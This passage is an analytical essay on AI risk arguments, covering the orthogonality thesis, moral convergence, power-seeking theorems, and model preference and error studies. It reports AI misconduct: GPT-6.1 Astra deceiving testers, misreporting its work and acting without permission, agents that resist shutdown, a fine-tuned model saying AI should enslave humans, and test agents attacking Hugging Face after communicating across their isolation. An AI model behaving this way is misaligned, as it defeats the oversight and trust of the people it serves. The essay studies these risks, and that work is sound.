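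Bostrom allows minor exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal in memory, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also depends on his narrow definition of intelligence, which covers working out how to reach a goal but not whether the goal is sensible. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday to avoid a headache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom can accept that judgment and still call the man intelligent, because the man could be very good at working out how to reach his goals.

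### Possible values and likely values

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, and it leaves open which ones people will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then arguing as if they had shown it to be likely. The criticism is fair, and it matters more for some conclusions than for others.

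| Conclusion | What it requires about values |
|---|---|
| Humanity's future would depend on a superintelligence | Nothing |
| Intelligence alone won't guarantee that AI is safe | Bad values can accompany high intelligence |
| A superintelligence would probably be disastrous | Bad values are likely, given how people would build it |
| A superintelligence would probably be good for people | Good values are likely, or well-meaning people keep control |

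The gorilla argument supports only the conclusion in the first row, and Bostrom's thesis supports only the one in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares want to establish the conclusion in the third row.

One argument for expecting AI to be dangerous is that very few of the goals a mind could have would leave room for people, so a mind with a random goal would almost certainly be dangerous. But developers don't pick goals at random. Car factories produce working cars even though nearly every way of assembling the parts would produce something that won't drive. Bostrom gives a better reason for pessimism when he argues that a system with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This was a serious worry in 2012, when many people expected programmers to write an AI system's goals by hand. Today's language models, however, learn from human writing,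 which contains a great deal of information about what people value.

A pessimist can reply that developers select models based on their behaviour in training, and that quite different goals can produce the same behaviour. A student who loves chemistry and a student who only wants to pass the exam will both study the textbook, and their teacher may not be able to tell them apart until the course is over. This reply explains how training could give a model the wrong goals, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

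### The argument that intelligence leads to goodness

Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, machines that kept making themselves more intelligent would also become more moral. David Hume, by contrast, thought that reason can show us how to get what we want but can't by itself make us want anything. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) makes the Humean case by pointing out that people might build a superintelligence for many purposes, from fighting wars and exploiting stock markets to comforting the lonely, and that it seems ridiculous to expect such different machines to end up wanting the same things.

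Optimists sometimes put Kant's idea in terms of wisdom. They expect a superintelligence to be superwise too, and they think a wise being would not destroy humanity. But "wisdom", like "intelligence" in arguments about power, can mean different things. If being wise includes having good aims, a superwise machine would be good by definition, but its skill at mathematics would not be evidence that it was wise. Wisdom could also mean only excellent judgement about what will happen and how to achieve one's aims. Intelligence probably does produce that kind of judgement, but a tyrant could have it too.

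The argument for convergence on good values has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths.
3. An agent that knew them would act on them.
4. Acting on them would be good for humans.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the first three together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he accepts that a superintelligence could be expected to give up a goal like making paperclips if all three are true, but he doubts that they are.

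Philosophers disagree about the first premise. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths of this kind, and 28% rejected it or leaned against it. People can still argue about ethics if there are no such truths, and Häggström says he does so almost daily. But these arguments usually appeal to something both sides already care about, and a machine might not care about any of it.

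The second premise is stronger than its critics tend to admit. Many moral mistakes involve factual mistakes, and an intelligent agent should make fewer of those. Until the 1980s, doctors often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that babies couldn't feel pain. Better evidence helped change this practice because the doctors already cared whether babies were in pain. Bostrom suggests that a superb planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral facts. It is conceivable that nobody can fully understand what is bad about pain without having felt it.

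The fourth premise is easy to overlook. If only pleasure matters morally, a perfectly moral superintelligence should turn as much matter as it can into whatever experiences the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be the best design. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered this possibility and proposed a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the superintelligence uses the other galaxies to produce pleasure.

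The argument needs all four premises, so it is weaker than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise a 60% chance, and thought they were independent, would give the whole argument 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If the premises tend to be true or false together, the figure should be higher. Häggström similarly argues that a chance of convergence reduces the risk from superintelligence without removing it. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 10%.

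### Knowing what is right and not caring

Thomas Jefferson, one of the most intelligent men of his time, called slavery a moral depravity, but he enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed only a handful. He may have cared about the wrong of slavery, but less than he cared about his comfort and his debts. That would fit Bostrom's point that even if moral beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could override them.

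In 2010 the psychologists Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people, and found the same pattern of judgements in all three groups. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. This conclusion is uncertain because the study was small and other researchers have found that psychopaths' moral judgements do differ from other people's.

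A defender of the third premise can say that a psychopath who calls cruelty wrong doesn't believe it and is only repeating what others say. Perhaps this is how we should use the word "believe". But if nobody counts as knowing a moral truth until it moves them, the third premise is true by definition and the second becomes much harder to defend. A machine that answered every ethical question correctly might still not count as knowing any moral truths. We would need an argument that intelligence leads an agent to care, which the third premise was meant to provide.

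Häggström considers a system whose only goal is to win games of Go and which has worked out that killing everyone would improve its chances. Suppose somebody points out that this would break the Ten Commandments, or leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering. The system could agree with both statements and carry on, because neither is about winning at Go. It would not be making a mistake about logic or any ordinary fact.

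An AI probably wouldn't replace its goal after thinking it over, because it would judge any other goal by the one it already has. If an AI that wants paperclips considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and the answer would nearly always be its present one. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker unless it adopts the new goal, and offers a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker would then change its goal at once, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

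This reasoning works best for a machine with a single clear goal that it applies to everything. Häggström concedes that his defence is a little circular, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible. People have many vague values and use some of them to correct others, and a language model trained on human writing may be more like a person than like the paperclip maker. Reflection could significantly change the values of such a system. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the suggestion that a reflecting mind might settle on one of several sets of values, depending on the values it started with.

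*The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivated anyone who understood them, a large part of Bostrom's graph would be empty. This seems right for minds that can understand moral truths. Bostrom replies that some very capable minds might be unable to understand them, or might not need to. The Oxford University Press essay makes the related point that even if Kant was right about rational agents, his argument might not apply to a machine that was extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without consciously aiming at anything.

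### Müller and Cannon's objection

Bostrom's answer assumes that a system can be intelligent enough to threaten humanity without being able to think seriously about its goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon deny this. Their paper *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) reduces the usual argument for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

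To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a goal that somebody else has supplied. If the two premises use "intelligence" in these different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. According to people who fear AI, it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon argue that a chess program that considers seizing the world's electricity is already thinking about more than chess, and they see no principled reason why it could question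 everything except its own goal.

Their examples make the objection look stronger than it is. One contrasts a foot soldier who follows orders with a general who decides to lose a battle to win the war, but winning the war is still a fixed aim for the general. In another, an adult lets a child win at chess. The adult already cares about the child's enjoyment, and remembering that during the game doesn't require a new final goal.

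Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider any thought that a human can, including the thought that killing everyone is bad. Being able to consider a claim doesn't mean accepting it. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" means "bad for my goal", the Go player would likewise reject as false the claim that killing people is bad in itself. For it to accept that claim, there would have to be moral truths that bind every agent and motivate every agent that recognises them, so Müller and Cannon's argument depends on the premises of the argument for convergence.

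A stronger argument is that people do reflect on their goals and change them. This shows that general intelligence doesn't require fixed goals, but it doesn't show that reflection improves goals. Someone who joins a violent movement may have thought hard about the meaning of life first. If a superintelligence could reason its way out of a bad goal, it might also reason its way out of a good one that its makers had given it.

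So the objection doesn't defeat the argument for risk, but it counts against treating a paperclip maker with an unshakeable goal as the standard picture of a superintelligence. Müller and Cannon themselves think powerful AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage, and they acknowledge that they may have made a mistake.

### Whether language models have stable preferences

Researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence, but they can check whether the values of existing AI systems change as the systems become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They gave 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model preferred. Each model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions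 with the order reversed, in case a model favoured whichever outcome came first.

They then looked for cycles, in which a model chooses a parrot over a bicycle, a bicycle over a holiday, and a holiday over a parrot. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles. For the largest models the rate was below 1%, so their answers were close to a ranking.

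To describe the ranking, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ, which measures how strongly the model favours it, and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If x has an average 1 point higher than y, and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This formula predicted the answers of more capable models better. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models picked the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

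More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train their models on much of the same text, though someone who believes in moral convergence might also have predicted it. Some of the shared preferences don't look like moral truths. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American ones, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might deny preferring one country's people to another's if someone asked it directly.

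The figure of ten to one is less alarming than it looks, because a large ratio can come from a slight preference in a model that barely distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives to the curve a ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, and b differs by 0.23, the exchange rate between them is e^(0.23/a). That is about 10 to 1 if a is 0.1, but only 1.6 to 1 if a is 0.5 and utility rises faster with N.

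Two results bear more directly on safety. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes in which an AI gains coercive power, which is reassuring, but they also gave lower scores to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed, which resembles the resistance to goal change that Häggström describes. Both results come from answers to hypothetical questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say they don't show that present models actively resist attempts to change them. The study is good evidence that preferences become more consistent as models get larger, but consistent preferences can still be bad, so the study gives little support to the idea that greater intelligence improves them.

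### How errors change with capability

If a future AI does something terrible, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or it may be behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind of failure grows as models improve. They had models answer the same question or attempt the same task at least 30 times, in most cases, and divided the error into two parts:

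error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, like a clock that always runs ten minutes slow, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence". A score of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a score of 1 means its failures have no consistent direction.

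The researchers tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with several sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its errors became. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because long attempts were more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

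Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so incoherence can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, which makes its incoherence 25%. A larger model with a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 8 has less than half the total error, but its incoherence is 50%.

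Bias on a science exam also mostly reflects what a model doesn't know. The open-ended safety questions had no single right answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the replies varied, not whether they leaned in a bad direction. The study gives good reason to expect more erratic failures on long tasks, but it is weaker evidence that harmful goals will be rare.

Its results don't necessarily conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who found more coherence in larger models. It measured how performance varied on problems with correct answers, whereas they averaged the answers to short questions about preferences. A person can have settled opinions and still make erratic mistakes when tired.

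### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor, and in some of them did not accurately report what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

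Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between getting a model to push through obstacles and keeping it within its limits. This trade-off plausibly explains the problem, because if developers reward a model for not giving up, it may learn to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle.

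The case shows that a more capable model isn't automatically better behaved. It doesn't show that capability makes behaviour worse, because OpenAI had also changed the training. The previous upgrade did improve behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which describes that model as better aligned than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evaluation included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its programming tool. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, so a model can improve on one test of alignment and get worse on another.

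In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" agrees that low rates of cheating in tests aren't the same as alignment, but maintains that Astra is more aligned than Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. The company evidently thought it could manage the problems.

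### What moral understanding shows about motivation

Language models are good at answering moral questions. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than a philosopher's advice in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist".

This removes one of the older worries about AI. Mazeika and colleagues recall the classic example in which a household robot is told to make dinner, finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. The robot fails because nobody has managed to write down everything people care about. A current language model would know, without special instructions, that the family doesn't want to eat the cat. This is progress, because a system has to know what people value before it can reliably act on those values.

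But a system also needs that knowledge to deceive people or tell them what they want to hear. A language model learns to continue many kinds of text, so it can use the same understanding to write a saint's words or a murderer's. GPT-6.1 Astra could presumably have explained why it is wrong to misreport your own work.

A 2025 experiment shows how easily a model's behaviour can change while it keeps most of its knowledge. Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards it gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no malicious answers.

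*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that a model rewarded for beneficial traits in realistic situations behaved better on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered. Because the company was testing its own methods, independent researchers would need to repeat the results. If they hold up, good traits in language models may spread from one area to another much as bad ones did in Betley's experiment, and developers would not have to teach every value separately.

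## Whether agents with many different goals would seek power

Even a superintelligence with strange values might do people little harm if it had no interest in power. Yann LeCun expects AI systems to have no such interest unless somebody gives it to them. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence by itself no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. People confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, they say, because the two went together in human evolution. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them rise above their rivals.

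Zador and LeCun point to intelligent animals that don't seek dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't try to dominate others. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to develop a survival instinct, which means their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". LeCun has since compared future AI systems to the staff of a politician or business leader, who are often smarter than their boss but mostly don't want the boss's job. Pinker had earlier complained that stories about robot takeovers "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", a remark quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016).

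LeCun and Pinker are right that a clever machine needn't want to rule anyone. This follows from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with intelligence. But power is also useful to agents that don't want it for its own sake. People with almost every aim in life file tax returns, even though they have no evolved instinct to do so, because a fine or a prison sentence would get in the way of whatever else they want. According to a comment on the forum post *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, even animals often seek dominance as a means to better mates or more food.

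Zador and LeCun mention HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on the crew to preserve itself. In the film, though, HAL explains that the mission is too important for the astronauts to jeopardise. A machine could reach that conclusion without any survival instinct, from a goal that people had set for it. Russell makes this point when he says that a machine can't finish its work once somebody has switched it off. LeCun's argument therefore removes a survival instinct as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power, but they could still seek it to achieve the goals people give them.

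### Selection by people

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI has not escaped natural selection, because companies and armed forces keep the AI systems that serve them best and drop the others. He expects this competition to produce selfish systems that want to dominate.

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* accepts that selection can act on software but compares it to dog breeding. For thousands of years people have killed dogs that attacked humans, or refused to breed from them, and most dogs are now friendly. In this account, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI systems easily meet that standard. People at OpenAI decided what to train and what to release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through natural selection. Customers also want safe and accurate systems, so companies hurry to fix a chatbot that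 encourages suicide or tells users to leave their spouses.

This is a good answer to Hendrycks as long as developers can see what they are selecting. The essay quotes Darwin's remark that human breeders "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. Developers are in the breeders' position, because they select models by how they behave in training, which may not reveal their goals.

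Human Progress also concedes that sheep, pigs and cattle still fight for their lives, even though breeding has made them docile. The essay contrasts them with a cow in one of Douglas Adams's novels that wants to be eaten and recommends the best cuts of itself to diners. It argues that AI developers should aim for that degree of submission, so that no system ever resists being switched off.

AI has no wild ancestor, so the reason sheep struggle may not apply to it. But breeders can also create new tendencies without meaning to. A farmer who bred only from the most persistent sheepdogs, because they work better, might end up with some that were very good at escaping. AI developers reward their systems for finishing tasks, which may be why GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without permission. When people select AI systems for usefulness, the systems may also learn to want whatever helps them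 finish the job.

### From useful to catastrophic

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. For example, a machine that counts grains of sand and a machine that looks for a cure for cancer could both use more computers. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom describes these means as making an agent more likely to succeed across many final goals and circumstances, and infers that they "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Later writers often group these together as power.

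The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this claim is too weak to support a prediction of disaster. He distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

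Writers who fear AI need to show that agents would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, but many of them define instrumental convergence as the weaker claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals. Thorstad illustrates the difference with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, far fewer would commit a serious crime to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks so few people try partly because most find the prospect unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

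In Thorstad's example, final goals restrain the agent. An AI system that cared about people as he does would leave the bank alone, while one that didn't would need another reason to do so, such as the risk of being caught. So instrumental convergence can't support a prediction of disaster without a premise about values. Pessimists usually supply one by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned.

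Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. To pose the kind of threat described in the third claim, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it would accept disempowering humans to get it. He considers two ways training might produce such a system.

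Developers might reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, a simulated gardener earned rewards for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the tomatoes. Russell imagines a superintelligence that must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives tumours to every living person to run more trials.

Training might also produce the wrong goal even when it rewards the right behaviour. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

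Thorstad thinks these examples depend on simple systems, or on imaginary ones that understand instructions very crudely. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence of what a model would do during a long task it could complete only by breaking the rules.

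### Counting reward functions

Several researchers have tried to strengthen the argument by proving theorems about power. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. The paper models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, such as rooms in a building. Each state has a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The list of rewards, called the reward function, represents the agent's final goals.

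They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- R(s) is the reward for being in state s.
- V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect, starting from s, if it always made the best choice.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value.
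- The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state has a lot of power if it is a good place to start when you don't yet know what you will want.

Suppose the reward of every state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent in a room with two exits, each leading to a state where it will stay, can choose the better of the two. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so this agent's power is 2/3. With eight exits, its power would be 8/9.

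Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on a particular way of choosing the rewards, so they started with any reward function and shuffled its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say one option is better than another for "most" reward functions if at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the other. They proved that, for most reward functions in this sense, a state has at least as much power as another if it offers the same possible futures under different labels and perhaps some extra ones. They also proved, under similar conditions, that moving towards the larger set of options tends to be the best choice.

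For example, imagine an agent that must choose between shutting down, going to a library and going to a garden, and that will stay wherever it goes. We can assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these options in six ways.

| Reward for shutdown | Reward for library | Reward for garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Library |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Library |
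| 2 | 1 | 3 | Garden |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Garden |

Shutdown is best in two of the six cases, or one third. If we draw the three rewards at random, the chance that shutdown is best is also one in three, since each state is equally likely to get the highest reward. With 99 other states to choose from, the chance would be one in a hundred. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid being shut down. They also conjecture, without proof, that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

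### Dreamland

Thorstad responds to the theorem by replacing the shutdown state with a region called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave once it has entered. Inside, the agent can move freely between many states, but in each of them it only does something harmless within its own computer, such as counting sheep.

Suppose that Dreamland has eight states and that the library and the garden are still available. If we draw rewards for these ten states at random, the best state will be in Dreamland eight times in ten. The same counting argument that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would go to Dreamland and stay there for ever.

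Anyone who trusts this result should expect that developers who couldn't persuade an AI system to switch off could avoid the danger by offering it enough varieties of sheep. Someone who finds that absurd will probably reply that an intelligent agent would notice how similar the eight states were, and would treat the whole of Dreamland much as it treats being switched off. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. But if the reply is right, we can't infer that an agent would avoid shutdown merely because the model represents shutdown as one state and everything else as many.

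The objection shows that the answer depends on how we divide the world into states, but it doesn't show a mistake in the proof. When we split shutdown into eight kinds of sheep-counting, the calculated chance that the agent would accept shutdown rose from 33% to 80%, although we had learned nothing new about the agent. Counting states can predict behaviour only if the agent would value the states differently and each is about equally likely to be its favourite.

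Turner and colleagues could reply that in the real world there are many more possible futures in which a machine is running than in which it is off, and that these futures differ in ways that matter for most goals. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about what machines will care about, and they would need to defend it with evidence about machines.

Shuffling the rewards also ignores how an agent came to have them. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the numbers, a crime has the highest value in three-quarters of the cases. Yet nobody would conclude that he was lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI system's values at random either. Power-seeking should be rarer than the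 shuffled cases suggest if training works fairly well, but it could be more common if training mainly rewards finishing tasks by any means.

Even a machine that avoided shutdown might not try to take over. It might stay on by being so useful that nobody wanted to turn it off. Also, power in the theorem means only the ability to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save whales gains power in this sense when it gets into a better position to save whales.

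### Agents with random goals

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a partly sceptical conclusion by a different route. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he asks which choices rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to make. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or allow more choices later, but finds none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

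Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that agents would seek power, and he tries to give one for the part of the claim he thinks is true.

In Tarsney's model, an agent is more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent gives every outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. It then chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by probability. Tarsney assumes almost nothing about the utilities: no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, and any pattern of preferences is possible except indifference to everything. He then compares four meanings of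 "more powerful".

| What makes one position more powerful than another | How likely an agent with random goals is to choose it |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones | More likely than not |
| It extends the range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain |
| It offers all the same lotteries after we relabel the outcomes, and some extra ones | At least as likely as not |
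| It extends the range in every direction after we relabel the outcomes | More likely than not |

The second row covers resources that help with almost anything, such as money. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. An agent with little money can raise any one of them to a probability of 40%, which leaves the others at 30% each. With more money, it can raise any one to 60%, which leaves the others at 20% each. If it gives the outcomes utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility is 0.55 in the poorer position and 0.70 in the richer one. It would accept a 20% risk of its worst outcome for an 80% chance at the richer position, because the expected utility of that gamble is 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, slightly more than 0.55.

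Gallow has complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then more of it is useful by definition. The same problem arises when people define intelligence as success at reaching goals. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary but denies that they are empty, since they also imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power. The results also apply to survival. An agent that stays on can usually still choose to do nothing, so it keeps the lottery it would have had if it had been switched off, and it gains others.

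This argument for survival is better than one based on counting states, and Dreamland doesn't refute it. However we divide up the outcomes, extra options can't make an agent worse off if it loses nothing by ignoring them. (Thorstad's reply still applies to the last two rows of the table, which relabel outcomes much as Turner's theorem relabels states.) But the argument works only if the agent loses nothing by staying on. An agent that wanted people to be able to switch it off would lose something by resisting them, and so would an agent that expected resistance to fail.

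Tarsney also proves a result that limits all the others. When each of two options allows something the other rules out, as is usual in real choices, no measure of power can rank every such pair in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

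| Agent | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with a boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is satisfied by most outcomes wants the power to veto an outcome, while an agent that is satisfied by few wants the power to make one more likely. We therefore can't predict what an agent will do from the idea that agents seek power until we know how easily it is satisfied.

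The uncertainty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent than absolute power, because it could then have its favourite outcome, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence would be more useful for predicting the behaviour of a superhuman system with a good chance of gaining such power. It would be of little use for predicting how systems behave in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't expect to come close to absolute power and seeking power is very risky.

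Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than they first appear to. Tarsney defends an idealised version of the claim that many agents would pursue power, while Thorstad's main target is the claim that they would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals or that alignment is hard. He also doesn't assume that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. For example, if a group of friends will each accept whatever pizza anyone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the choice of pizza.

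Thorstad and Tarsney differ more over what follows from our ignorance. Thorstad holds that a claim as strong as catastrophic power-seeking needs an equally strong argument, and he doesn't find one. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Both positions are reasonable, because someone can fail to prove that a bridge will collapse and still have good reason not to drive over it. But to decide how worried to be, we need at least a rough probability, and a proof about agents with random goals can't give us one for agents that people have trained.

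Tarsney considers the possibility that training could make an agent dislike seeking power, even when power would be useful. He suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it, so on balance it should still lean towards power. But developers who managed to instil such a dislike would know something about the agent's attitude to power.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

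In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises when about 700 of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Three outside researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

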